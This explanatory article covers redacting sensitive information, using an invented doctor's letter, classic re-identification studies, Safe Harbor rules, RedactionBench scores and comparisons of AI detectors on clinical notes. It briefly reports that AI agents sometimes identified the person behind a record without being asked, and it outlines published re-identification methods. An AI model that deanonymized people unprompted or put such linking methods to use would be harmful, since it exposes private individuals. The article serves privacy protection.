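# Can AI Be Trusted to Redact Sensitive Information That Other AI Systems Try to Recover?

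## What redaction has to withstand

Redaction means removing or covering selected information in a record so that its holder can release the rest. Courts redact filings, hospitals redact patients' notes before researchers see them, and government agencies redact files before answering public requests. The word is much older than this use and once meant to edit or to put into writing. Kaur (2025), in *'Redact' resurfaces with the Epstein files*, dates the sense of concealment to around the middle of the twentieth century and cites a New York appellate opinion from 1957 as an early example. Photocopying and the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 then gave many more readers access to government records, and American agencies adopted the solid black rectangle to control what those readers saw.

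AI systems now propose many of the passages to redact. They can also perform de-redaction, which means recovering redacted content from traces in the file or inferring it from what remains.

The basic terms are easiest to see on an example. Here is an invented letter from one small-town doctor to another:

> Dear Dr. Weems,
>
> Thank you for seeing Joan Tarrant (born March 14, 1961; record no. 448213) on June 3. Mrs. Tarrant is the only veterinarian in Cobb's Ferry and has not worked since the fire at her clinic in February. Her daughter tells me that she is drinking again. Please call her on 555-0142 before you change the prescription.
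>
> Dr. L. Hoyt

The patient's name, record number and telephone number are direct identifiers, because each points to Joan Tarrant by itself. Her birth date, sex, town, occupation and appointment date are indirect identifiers, which are facts that many people share but that can single someone out in combination. Statisticians call a set of such facts a quasi-identifier. The sentence about drinking is the sensitive part, but it does little harm until a reader can attach it to a person. Re-identification means working out which real person a record is about after its identifiers have been removed.

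Masking replaces chosen words with a black box or a placeholder such as [NAME] and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose the hospital's rule is to mask five items in Hoyt's letter (both mentions of the patient's name, the birth date, the record number and the telephone number) and to leave the doctors' names visible. A program misses "Mrs. Tarrant", masks the other four items, and mistakenly masks both doctors' names. Its recall, the share of items needing redaction that it masked, is four out of five, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its redactions that were correct, is four out of six, or 67%. The 80% recall overstates how well the program protected the patient, because the surname it missed still reveals who she is.

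### Three kinds of failure

A redacted letter can still reveal sensitive information if someone missed an item, if a hidden item is still in the file, or if a reader can infer what was removed.

A missed item, like the overlooked "Mrs. Tarrant", is one that nobody marked, so it is released in plain view. An item left in the file was marked, but only on the surface. For example, a black rectangle drawn over words in a PDF can leave them underneath, where anyone can select and copy them. Both failures occurred when the US Justice Department released its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in December 2025. Survivors who had asked for anonymity found their names published, Kaur reports, while readers recovered other redacted text by copying and pasting it. Ink can also leave words readable. In 2023, Sony revealed confidential information about its PlayStation business after someone redacted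 documents with a black Sharpie.

Inference can identify someone even when the redactor makes neither mistake. Even if all five items are masked correctly and deleted thoroughly, the remaining text still describes the only veterinarian in Cobb's Ferry.

Each failure needs its own test, since success on one is no evidence about the others. A tool that deletes marked text flawlessly would still leave Joan Tarrant's surname in the letter if nobody had marked it, and a reviewer who caught every name might not think of the fire. To test for missed items, a second reader who has not seen the marks can list what should be removed and compare the list with the marks. To test for items left in the file, someone has to open the finished file and try to extract the hidden text. To test for inference, a person or program with outside sources has to try to identify her from the released version.

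### What statisticians learned from tables

Researchers studied inference from released records long before anyone used AI to redact. This work belongs to disclosure control, the statistical discipline of releasing data while limiting what readers can learn about individuals. Its best-known case comes from Massachusetts, where the agency that bought health insurance for state employees had the medical records of about 135,000 employees and relatives. Believing the data were anonymous, the agency gave them to researchers and sold them to industry. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for twenty dollars and matched it to the medical records on ZIP code (the US postal code), birth date and sex. Sweeney (2002) recounts in *k-Anonymity* that six people on the voter list had the same birth date as the governor, William Weld. Three of them were men,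 and only Weld lived in his ZIP code.

Sex, ZIP code and date of birth can together identify a person because there are so many possible combinations. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and 100 years of birth dates make 365,000 combinations, while Cambridge had only 54,805 voters. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used 1990 census figures to estimate that these three facts were likely to single out 87% of Americans. The share fell to 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and to 18% with county.

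Sweeney's 87% is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the gap because he lacked the details of Sweeney's method, but he suspected that the way the 1990 census reported ages by ZIP code contributed to it. Golle's figure is safer to quote because he set out his method for others to check. He also found that replacing the full date of birth with the month and year lowers the share of people singled out to 4.2%, and that using the year alone lowers it to 0.2%.

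To name the person behind a unique record, an attacker also needs a list with names on it. Sweeney later tried to name volunteers who had put their DNA data online through the Personal Genome Project. About 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that she named 241 of these, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of those names, allowing for nicknames. Recall and precision can measure an attack as well as a redaction, and hers had middling recall and very high precision.

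Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of indirect identifiers in it appears in at least k rows, so that nobody stands in a group smaller than k. The publisher gets there by coarsening values or deleting them. In this invented release from a clinic, k is 2:

| Row | ZIP code | Born | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6204* | 1960s | F | Alcohol dependence |
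| 2 | 6204* | 1960s | F | Alcohol dependence |
| 3 | 6205* | 1970s | M | Broken arm |
| 4 | 6205* | 1970s | M | Broken leg |
| 5 | 6205* | 1970s | M | Depression |

Someone who knows that Joan Tarrant is in the table, and roughly where she lives and how old she is, cannot tell whether she is row 1 or row 2, but can still learn her diagnosis because it is the same in both rows. The men in the other group have different diagnoses, but a neighbor who has seen one of them walking without a cast can rule out both fractures. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues described both weaknesses and estimated how common the first would be. In a table of 60,000 records in groups of five, with three equally likely diagnoses unrelated to the other columns, about one group in 81 would share a single diagnosis, exposing some 740 people. They proposed a further rule that the sensitive values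 in each group must be varied.

Both rules assume that the publisher can predict which columns an outsider might know. That assumption failed in 2006, when Netflix, then a DVD rental service, released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) considered an attacker who knows a handful of films that a subscriber rated, with approximate dates. Their program scores every record in the release by how well it fits those ratings, giving more weight to films that few people rated. It accepts the best record only if it scores well above the second-best. Eight ratings were enough to pick out 99% of records, even with two of the ratings wrong and the dates off by up to two weeks. Two ratings were enough for 68% of records when the dates were accurate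 to within three days.

Those percentages measure how distinctive the records are, not how many subscribers anyone actually named, because the researchers drew the attacker's knowledge from the dataset itself. To link records to real people, they compared the release with the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users and found two strong matches, which they could not confirm. They called the exercise a proof of concept. Even so, the work made it hard to keep sorting columns into identifying and harmless, because a few film ratings together can identify someone even though no single rating does. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) look back on the work in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* and note that 33 bits of information, equivalent to 33 yes-or-no questions that each halve the field, are enough to single out anyone on Earth.

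*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) proves that k-anonymity can fail even when a publisher treats every column as identifying, if the publisher coarsens the data no more than necessary. If both women in the clinic's table had been born in 1961, for example, the clinic could have printed the year and kept them indistinguishable. It printed "1960s", so a reader who knows the clinic's procedure learns that their birth years differ. Cohen also tested published student records from Harvard and MIT online courses, which experts had k-anonymized to comply with US education privacy law. He identified three students using LinkedIn and judged thousands more to be potentially vulnerable.

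Differential privacy sets a requirement for the procedure that publishes the results. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017, updating their 2006 paper) requires enough random noise in the output that any result is almost equally likely whether or not a given person's record is in the data. The parameter ε sets how close the two probabilities must be. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker already knows. The US Census Bureau and large technology companies use the method for statistics, but it gives Dr. Hoyt's hospital no rule for which words of a letter to black out.

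### Why a letter is harder than a table

The publisher of a table can coarsen a whole column at once, but the identifying facts in a letter can appear in any sentence and take any form. Hoyt's letter reveals Joan Tarrant's sex through small words such as "Mrs.", "she" and "her", and her occupation through a remark about something else. Counting the people who share such a fact is also hard. Golle could look up the number of women of a given age in a ZIP code, but no census table lists people whose clinics burned down in February. Without that count, the hospital cannot tell how many other people the letter could describe, so it cannot apply k-anonymity.

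Text also contains the rare details that made the Netflix records so easy to match. The word "only" in front of "veterinarian" does more to identify her than her birth date would. A redactor can coarsen the phrase to "a professional in a rural area", but has to notice it first and then decide how vague to make it. For a long time, text had some protection because matching it to a person took a skilled investigator. That protection is weakening. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that AI agents can do such matching from raw text.

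### Who is reading

How much of the letter must be redacted depends on who will read it and what they already know. A curious reader far from Cobb's Ferry knows only what is on the page, but can search for the town's one veterinarian in a minute. A journalist has archives, sources and weeks to spend, and perhaps a good public reason for looking. A stalker starts with Joan Tarrant's name, age and habits and searches the release for the record that fits. A rival, such as the veterinary practice in the next town, knows about the fire and wants to know whether she will reopen. A state can compare the letter with tax, insurance and telephone records that no other reader holds. An automated agent may start out knowing nothing about her, but it can run web searches on every letter in a release of ten thousand. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents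 sometimes identified the person in a record without being asked.

The people closest to the subject are the hardest to guard against. Machanavajjhala and colleagues give the example of a neighbor who sees the ambulance arrive, and Narayanan and Shmatikov thought that chatting with a colleague about films might reveal enough ratings to identify the colleague. Privacy law often ignores such people. Cohen points out that the European Union's data protection regulation considers only the means an attacker is "reasonably likely" to use, and that the US education privacy rules assume an attacker without personal knowledge of the circumstances. A release might satisfy such rules and still let many people in Cobb's Ferry learn that Joan Tarrant is drinking.

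No publisher can list everything all these readers know, and attacks improve after the data is released. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore want whoever releases the data to bear the burden of showing that nobody can link the records to individuals.

Taken literally, that standard would stop most releases. Over-redaction, which removes information that should have been released, also does harm. Sweeney warned that suppression can leave data "practically useless" for statistics, and the Justice Department drew complaints about the Epstein files both for exposing names and for blacking out whole pages. A hospital can raise recall by masking anything faintly suspicious, but this usually lowers precision. Exposure harms the person in the record, and nobody can take the information back, while over-redaction harms readers and can be repaired later by a fuller release, if anyone presses for one.

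The balance also depends on what the reader needs. For a study of how rural doctors prescribe, the hospital could cut the town and the fire from Hoyt's letter and lose almost nothing. A reporter investigating the fire would need those two facts but not the mention of drinking.

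## Deciding what must be hidden

Before a person or program can redact Dr. Hoyt's letter, the hospital has to say what to remove. It can give a fixed list of kinds of information, or it can explain who will read the letter and why, and let the redactor judge which facts are safe to show.

### Fixed lists

The best-known list in the United States is Safe Harbor, part of the federal health privacy rule. Once a hospital meets Safe Harbor's terms, the rule no longer restricts what it does with the records. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, lists 18 categories to remove, including names, telephone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, license plates, fingerprints and full-face photographs. Hospitals must also remove any location smaller than a state, although they may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover.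 They may keep only the year of any date tied to the patient, and must put everyone aged 90 or over in a single group.

A list is easy to check. Two clerks working from Safe Harbor would mark Hoyt's letter in much the same way, and an auditor could search the released version for anything shaped like a telephone number. The guidance also settles many borderline cases, such as initials and the last four digits of a Social Security number, both of which must be removed. Some doubt remains because a redactor has to recognize an item before applying the list. "5/97" in a medical record might be a date or a ratio. A hospital may keep a stray "Newark, NJ" in its intake notes if it is unclear whether the patient lives there.

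Lists miss facts that identify a person but belong to no category. HHS gives the examples of a patient whose record lists the occupation "former president of the State University" and one whose unusually large multiple birth made the news. Safe Harbor covers such people with two clauses that call for judgment. The eighteenth category includes any other unique "number, characteristic, or code", and a hospital cannot rely on the list if it has "actual knowledge" that the remaining facts could identify someone. Having read studies of re-identification does not by itself count as such knowledge. A program could therefore handle the other 17 categories perfectly, and someone would still have to check for facts like the patient's occupation.

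### Judgment in context

The usual theory behind the other kind of rule is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) summarizes it as the view that information flows should follow the norms of the context in which they occur. Hoyt may tell Dr. Weems that Joan Tarrant is drinking because both doctors are treating her, but sending the same sentence to her bank would break the norm.

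Freedom-of-information law contains rules of this kind. Exemption 5 of the US Act lets an agency withhold internal memos and letters that an outsider could not obtain in a lawsuit against the agency. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* lists the three privileges that agencies invoke most often under the exemption. They protect internal deliberation, lawyers' preparations for litigation, and advice between lawyer and client. To apply the deliberation privilege, a reviewer has to know whether the memo came before the agency's decision, and the memo may not show this.

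Company secrecy rules can require judgment even when they look like lists. A research poster from the ACTION Institute, a US center for AI and cybersecurity, gives the sample guideline "chemical compound names are confidential". A redactor who took this literally would black out "water", so the redactor has to know which compounds a competitor would care about.

A contextual rule can catch facts that nobody thought to list and leave in harmless ones that a list would remove. But it is hard to audit, because someone who doubts a redaction has to repeat the whole judgment with the same background knowledge, and may reach a different answer in good faith.

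### One letter under both rules

Suppose Hoyt's letter is going to researchers who study how rural doctors prescribe. The hospital's contextual rule is to remove whatever would let an outsider identify the patient and keep the clinical facts and their timing. The table compares this rule with Safe Harbor's 17 specific categories, leaving out the two clauses that call for judgment.

| Fact in the letter | Safe Harbor's specific categories | Contextual rule |
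|---|---|---|
| Patient's name | Remove | Remove |
| Day and month of birth | Remove | Remove |
| Record number | Remove | Remove |
| Telephone number | Remove | Remove |
| Cobb's Ferry | Remove | Remove |
| Appointment on June 3 | Remove | Keep |
| Out of work since February | Remove the month | Keep |
| Only veterinarian in town | Keep | Remove |
| Fire at her clinic | Keep | Remove |
| Doctors' names | Keep | Remove |
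| Year of birth | Keep | Keep |
| Drinking | Keep | Keep |

The list requires hospitals to remove the town, but HHS does not require them to remove doctors' names, so anyone can look up where Dr. Hoyt practices and then find the local veterinarian. The list also requires them to remove June 3, which the researchers need and an outsider could hardly use. To keep that date, a US hospital would have to replace Safe Harbor with the privacy rule's other route, in which an expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small.

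With a different reader, the right-hand column would change but the middle column would stay the same. The hospital would hide the drinking, rather than the patient's identity, from the reporter investigating the fire.

### RedactionBench and the limits of agreement

*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests how often people agree on such judgments and how well AI systems perform. It has 200 documents in 11 categories, including medical records, emails, legal papers, computer code and server logs. About half started from real documents, which the researchers filled with invented personal details. They labeled items mandatory if a redactor should remove them in any context, and contextual if the decision depends on facts outside the document. The redactor should keep all other text.

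Their measure, the R-Score, runs from 0 to 1:

R-Score = mandatory items covered ÷ (all mandatory items + penalties for partly covered contextual items + penalties for redacting text to keep)

A half-covered mandatory item earns half a point. A contextual item does not lower the score if the redactor leaves it alone or covers it completely. The program described earlier caught four of the five items in Hoyt's letter and masked both doctors' names. If the five items were mandatory and the doctors' names were text to keep, it would score 4 ÷ (5 + 2), or 0.57. If the doctors' names were contextual, the same output would score 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80.

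The score penalizes missed and needless redactions almost equally. With five mandatory items, one miss gives 0.80 and one needless redaction gives 0.83. A hospital that fears exposure more than over-redaction would want misses reported separately.

Brynjólfsson and colleagues tested 35 models, two of which were the same files under different names. The table gives average scores for the four large general-purpose models and two of the smaller specialized ones. The right-hand column covers 48 documents that people also redacted.

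| Redactor | All 200 documents | 48 documents in the human study |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Gretel GLiNER | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| People, by majority vote | not tested | 0.77 |

The large models did much better on prose and forms than on machine records. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.90 on business paperwork such as pay stubs and shipping labels, but 0.44 on logs. All four models date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may well score higher.

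The human figure of 0.77 is a modest standard. The researchers recruited 85 American adults with university degrees through an online platform and gave each of them passages of up to 25 lines from 10 or 11 documents. They calculated the figure from the most common decision on each character, so it reflects the group's combined decisions rather than a typical person's performance. The participants were also not professional redactors. Their final scores depended partly on the redactions already on the page when they started, which the researchers took as a sign that they were not experts.

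The participants removed 89.4% of the mandatory items and left in place 94.1% of the text they were meant to keep. They also removed 47.7% of the contextual items, but the benchmark has no correct answer for those, so this figure is not an error rate. Two participants disagreed about 33% of the time on contextual items, compared with 18% on mandatory items. Random choices would have produced disagreement about half the time, so participants must have largely agreed on some contextual items. They also varied in how readily they removed contextual items, with some removing nearly all of them and others hardly any.

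In the passages they read, contextual items outnumbered mandatory ones by more than three to one. That ratio probably overstates the number of real privacy decisions, because the researchers also labeled some punctuation as contextual. Their worked example counts the quotation marks around a vehicle number as two contextual items. Even so, educated adults disagree about much of what a redactor might remove from an ordinary document.

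### What an accuracy figure can mean

Accuracy measures how closely a system's output matches an answer key that somebody wrote. Suppose a program applies Safe Harbor's specific categories flawlessly to Hoyt's letter and removes the seven facts in the middle column. Against that list, its recall and precision are both 100%. The contextual rule calls for removing eight facts, and the program removed only five of them, so against that rule the same output has a recall of 63% and a precision of 71%.

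Developers' lists vary just as widely. Distil-PII, a family of small redaction models in the test, is instructed to remove sex and marital status but keep city names. Safe Harbor requires removing city names and does not list sex or marital status. Brynjólfsson and colleagues complain that each developer defines its own categories, so each model does best on its own benchmark. A hospital that reads "98% accurate" in a brochure needs to know which list the developer used and how the developer scored items that people disagree about.

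A high R-Score would also be inconclusive, because it would show that a model finds the mandatory items and marks clean boundaries, but not whether it chose well among the contextual ones. The benchmark also assumes a reader who consults no outside sources, so it does not test whether someone could find the only veterinarian in Cobb's Ferry.

The large models also had little guidance on what to remove. Their instructions named a few kinds of information, such as addresses and account numbers, and added "anything that could identify a person or sensitive entity". *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) instead paired 514 texts with 187 written security policies, so that a model's choices could be compared with a stated rule.

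### Broad rules and vague rules

Advocates of open government have long argued that vague rules invite over-redaction. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington that collects declassified US documents, published examples of officials blacking out text that other officials had already released. One memo, on whether the killings in Rwanda amounted to genocide, came out in full in 2001. In 2003 a State Department reviewer withheld its last paragraph on national security grounds. In 2007 another reviewer restored that paragraph but withheld a first-page passage that doubted the size of the death toll, citing Exemption 5, as a privileged internal communication. In 2012 the Clinton Presidential Library restored the first page and withheld the last paragraph again. In another case, reviewers removed a mention of the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet's taste for pisco sours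 from a biographical sketch that was already public.

These cases show that the rules allowed opposite readings of the same paragraph, but not how often reviewers disagree, because the National Security Archive chose them to make a point. *Redactions*, an essay from a blog on nuclear secrecy, explains that this happens because several agencies hold copies of the same document, and each sends its copy to reviewers who have a great deal of individual discretion in interpreting written guides. The law is supposed to favor disclosure. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, follows the Supreme Court in treating disclosure as the Act's "dominant objective", and it puts the burden of proof on the agency. But requesters cannot see the hidden text, which makes it hard for them to argue that it was harmless.

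The privacy case for broad rules is that nobody can list every identifying fact in advance. Few people would have listed film ratings before the Netflix release. Exposing information is also a worse mistake than redacting too much. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) points out that hospitals have long favored recall for this reason.

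These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a rule can be broad without being vague. "Remove every place smaller than a state" is a broad rule, but two clerks will apply it the same way. Reviewers of the Rwanda memo could not agree on what Exemption 5 protected, even though it covers only internal documents. A hospital can make its rules as broad as privacy requires if it spells out the test and gives examples.

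### Writing a rule that a model can apply

The children's hospital study by Palacios and colleagues offers a good model. The first version of their instructions listed Safe Harbor's categories with an example of each. They then added local identifiers that an outsider would not recognize, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, pager numbers and building names, and the new version caught most of the local items that the first had missed. HHS had warned that acronyms known to only a few employees can lead to both missed items and needless redactions.

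The researchers also wrote a section on what to keep, with pairs of wrong and right redactions. It covered clock times, laboratory results, drug doses, ages under 90, family words such as "mother" and common medical abbreviations. Finally, they instructed the model to redact any doubtful item that could identify a specific person.

A rule for Hoyt's letter could follow the same plan:

> This letter will go to university researchers who study how rural doctors prescribe. They can search the web but have no other hospital records. Remove the names of patients, relatives and doctors, all record and telephone numbers, the day and month of birth, and any place smaller than the state. Remove any other fact that a web search could tie to one person. For example, remove "the only veterinarian in Cobb's Ferry" and "the fire at her clinic", but keep "is retired" and "has not worked since February".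 Also remove "the Ferry", which means Cobb's Ferry, and "Mill House", which is our alcohol clinic. Keep diagnoses, drugs, doses, treatment dates and words such as "daughter". If you are unsure, remove the passage, mark it as doubtful and give your reason in one line.

The opening lines give the model the context it needs to apply a contextual rule. The web-search test is broad, but a reviewer can repeat it. The last line lets a person find the doubtful cases and restore any that the model removed needlessly. An agency answering a freedom-of-information request has to justify whatever it withholds, so it might instead leave doubtful passages visible in the draft and send them to a lawyer before release.

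The hospital can test the rule's wording before it involves a model. Two employees independently apply the rule to the same twenty letters and compare their marks. Wherever the marks differ, the rule needs another example.

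## Finding sensitive passages in text with AI

Once the hospital has a rule, a program must find every passage in the letter that the rule covers. Redaction programs do this with pattern matching, trained entity recognizers or prompted language models, and many combine these methods.

### Pattern rules

A pattern rule describes the shape of an identifier, such as three digits, a hyphen and four digits for a telephone number. That rule finds 555-0142 in Dr. Hoyt's letter. Many pattern programs also look up each word in lists of first names, surnames and places. These lists would contain "Joan" but perhaps not "Tarrant".

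The hospital can often fill that gap, because its records show who the letter is about. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) calls this person the known entity. A program that takes "Joan Tarrant" from the patient's record and searches the letter for each part of that name would catch "Mrs. Tarrant", but not a misspelling or the daughter's name.

Pattern rules make few needless redactions but miss many identifiers. In the Texas Children's Hospital study by Palacios and colleagues, patterns alone caught 57.4% of the identifiers, and 96.4% of their redactions were correct. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers in those notes, which helps pattern rules because dates follow predictable formats. The rules have no such format to match in a fact like "the only veterinarian".

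### Trained entity recognizers

A trained recognizer is a neural network that labels every word in a text. People first mark the names, dates and places in a large set of notes, and training adjusts the network until its labels match theirs. In new text, the network uses the words on both sides of each word to choose a label such as "start of a name", "continuation of a name" or "none". Almost any word between "Mrs." and "is the only veterinarian" is a surname, so a recognizer can find "Tarrant" there even if no list of names contains it.

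A recognizer can apply only the labels it learned. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) tested two recognizers whose training data had no labels for places or web addresses, and both scored zero on those categories. General-purpose recognizers also mark too much in medical text. Palacios and colleagues combined one with patterns and got 77.3% recall but only 34.4% precision, because it marked drugs, diagnoses and body parts as sensitive.

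### Prompted language models

A prompted language model receives the redaction rule in plain language, followed by the document. It can return the whole text with placeholders, or list the passages to remove and leave the masking to a simpler program. Listing is safer for the document because a model that retypes the text may change it. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, warn that language models can alter clinical facts while redacting, and that precision gives a lost diagnosis the same weight as a lost "the".

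Of these detectors, only a language model could follow the hospital's instruction to remove anything a web search could link to one person, and so mark the mention of the fire at the clinic. But it is much slower. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, timed a small recognizer at about 2,000 words a second and a large language model at 10.

### Combining detectors

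The usual way to combine detectors is to run them all on the same text and mask whatever any of them marks. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, measured the effect on nursing notes from an intensive care unit:

| Detectors | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Trained recognizer | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model | 95.6% | 87.6% |
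| Recognizer and language model | 98.7% | 57.1% |
| All of them | 98.7% | 56.2% |

Recall rose because the detectors missed different things. The recognizer found 19 of the 23 places that the language model had missed. Precision fell because the detectors' needless redactions also added up. Patterns added no measurable recall, but Burkin kept them because they give the same result every time. His program returns no text if any detector crashes, since a half-redacted note could be mistaken for a finished one.

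Adding a step that removes marks is riskier. When Burkin had the language model check its own findings, it rejected about a quarter of the real identifiers, and precision rose by only 3.3 points. The check worked better when it could reject only the recognizer's marks, excluding those on places. It then wrongly rejected two identifiers and raised precision by 11.9 points.

Burkin next tested the settings on notes from other patients, which contained 889 identifiers. The combination with the recognizer missed 10 of them at 54% precision, and the one without it missed 31 at 83% precision. An older program called deid, which uses only rules and dictionaries, missed 24, and none of his combinations had significantly better recall than deid. However, deid's developers had built it on this same collection of notes.

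### The Texas Children's Hospital study

Palacios and colleagues compared eight language models with two purpose-built systems on 100 notes from the hospital's cancer service, in which trained staff had marked 5,322 identifiers. The purpose-built systems were Stanford's TiDE, which combines patterns with a recognizer, and OpenMed PII, a recognizer trained to find personal information. The researchers ranked the systems by F1, which combines recall (R) and precision (P) as 2PR ÷ (P + R) and is high only when both are high.

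Claude Sonnet 4.6, given a prompt that listed Safe Harbor's categories, did best, with 96.0% recall, 88.3% precision and an average F1 of 0.918 over five runs. TiDE had 75.9% recall and an F1 of 0.779, and OpenMed PII had 80.1% recall and an F1 of 0.743. DeepSeek V3.2 caught more identifiers than Sonnet, with 98.3% recall, but made 2,264 needless redactions, compared with Sonnet's 679. The researchers ran the models in May and June 2026, so the results do not cover stronger models released since.

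The gap between the language models and TiDE depends on the notes. TiDE normally receives a list of each patient's real identifiers, but the researchers withheld it to make the comparison fair. In the cancer notes, TiDE found only 47.9% of telephone numbers, a category that included pager codes and internal extensions. The researchers also tested the systems on 49 neurology notes from the same hospital that contained mostly standard identifiers. TiDE had the highest recall of any system on these notes, 97.6%, and its F1 score was 0.866, close to the best language model's 0.894. A hospital whose notes contain few local codes might gain little from switching from TiDE to a language model.

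Sonnet missed 211 identifiers in the main run, and 61 of them were local ones such as the abbreviation "TCH". Naming four kinds of local identifier in the prompt recovered 48 of the 61. The researchers had chosen those kinds by studying misses in the same notes, so the gain on new notes would probably be smaller. The longer prompt also lowered precision from 88.1% to 80.7%, because the model began removing clinical details. Adding a list of things to keep raised precision to 82.9%.

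The researchers also built 14 designs that called language models more than once. In some, one model redacted and another audited the result, while in others several models or runs voted. None had a higher F1 than a single pass with the best instructions. Palacios and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a second pass over the same note has no new information. A vote among three models raised recall slightly, from 98.1% to 98.6%, but it lowered precision and required three model calls per note.

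### Errors in the answer key

The language models also marked 414 apparent identifiers that the human answer key lacked. The scoring counted these as needless redactions until an expert reviewed 49 of them and found that all 49 were real identifiers, including operating-room codes, hospital abbreviations and building names. The 49 came from the ten notes where the models' marks differed most from the key, so some of the others may still be mistakes.

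Those 49 contained 22 different terms. When the researchers marked every occurrence of these terms in the ten notes, the number of identifiers in the key rose from 1,531 to 1,758. Sonnet's recall with the first prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7% when measured against this corrected key. With the prompt that named local identifiers and listed what to keep, recall was 98.1%.

A hospital can find some of the errors in its answer key by having someone review every passage that a model marks but the key does not. This review will not find identifiers that neither the model nor the key marks, and the score does not count those as misses.

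### From identifiers to documents

Because one missed identifier can expose a patient, a hospital also needs to know how many notes leak. The 97 Texas notes that contained identifiers had about 55 each. If a program catches each identifier with probability r, and every catch is independent of the others, it catches all 55 with probability r^55. The chance of at least one miss is 1 − r^55:

| Recall per identifier | Chance that a note leaks at least one |
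|---|---|
| 96% | 89% |
| 99% | 42% |
| 99.9% | 5% |

To bring that chance down to 1%, the program would need a recall of about 99.98%.

Most of those leaks would be dates, which are usually less dangerous than names. About 12 of the 55 identifiers in a typical note were names. Sonnet caught 92.8% of names with the first prompt and 97.1% after the researchers added the local categories. By the same formula, the chance of missing at least one name falls from 59% to 30%. Some of these names belong to staff, so the chance of exposing the patient's name is lower.

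Real misses are not independent. A program that does not recognize "TCH" will miss it every time it appears in a note, and one that mistakes a patient's surname for a place may do so throughout the file. At 96% recall, a program misses an average of 2.2 identifiers in a note of 55. Every note leaks if the misses are spread evenly, but only 4% of notes leak if the program misses everything in those notes and nothing in the rest, so we can't tell from recall alone how many notes leak.

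The Texas results lie in between. DeepSeek's recall of 98.3% would leave about 39% of notes clean if its misses were independent and every note had 55 identifiers. It left about 60% clean, partly because its misses clustered and partly because short notes have fewer identifiers to miss. No model left more than 65% of notes clean with the first prompt. When misses cluster, fewer notes leak, but each leaking note exposes more identifiers. A hospital has to check a sample of whole notes to learn how many of its own notes leak.

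### New hospitals, names and languages

A program's recall at one hospital may not hold at another. *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes* (Moore, Ranisau and colleagues, 2023) compared six programs on six collections of medical text. A recognizer trained on i2b2, a public benchmark of hospital records, found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes from a Boston hospital, while two dictionary-based programs each found 97%.

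This comparison favors the dictionaries, because one was developed on those same notes and the other on notes from the same hospital. On an older set of discharge summaries, the two programs found only 39% and 47% of names. On radiology reports from a Toronto children's hospital, they found 50% and 57%, and the recognizer found 14%. The result is better evidence for local knowledge than for dictionaries. Training on i2b2 also doesn't always lead to such a low score. The recognizer that Burkin tested on nursing notes from the same Boston collection had also learned from i2b2, and it caught 87% of identifiers of all kinds.

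Recognizers get worse at finding names in notes from a new source, and the drop is especially large for hospital names. A recognizer that Posada and colleagues trained on Stanford notes found 79% of hospital names in other Stanford notes but only 39% in the i2b2 notes. The share of doctors' names it found fell much less, from 90% to 85%.

Recall can also depend on where a person's name comes from. Zambare and colleagues trained recognizers on English-language notes with American names, addresses and telephone numbers, then tested them after replacing these identifiers with invented ones in the style of other countries. Recall for BERT, a widely used type of recognizer, fell from 99% to between 75% and 83% on Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French and Bengali identifiers. A large language model stayed at 95% or above but made many needless redactions. Training BERT on varied identifiers restored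 its recall to at least 98%, even for a language left out of the training. Recall for men's and women's names generally differed by no more than five percentage points. Real names may be harder to detect than the invented ones, because the software that generated them draws on fixed lists, some of them short.

Language models have trouble with rare names that resemble other words. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, disease, mineral or bacterium. They put these names into two-sentence passages that could describe either a person or a thing. For example, "traces of Adomite" could refer to a man with that surname or be mistaken for a reference to the mineral adamite. Across 12 models, recall was 20% to 40% lower than for common American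 first names. Newer models generally caught more of the names but made about as many false identifications. In practice, a program that mistakes a surname for a town will still mask it if the rule covers towns, but it will leave a surname that it mistakes for a mineral in the text.

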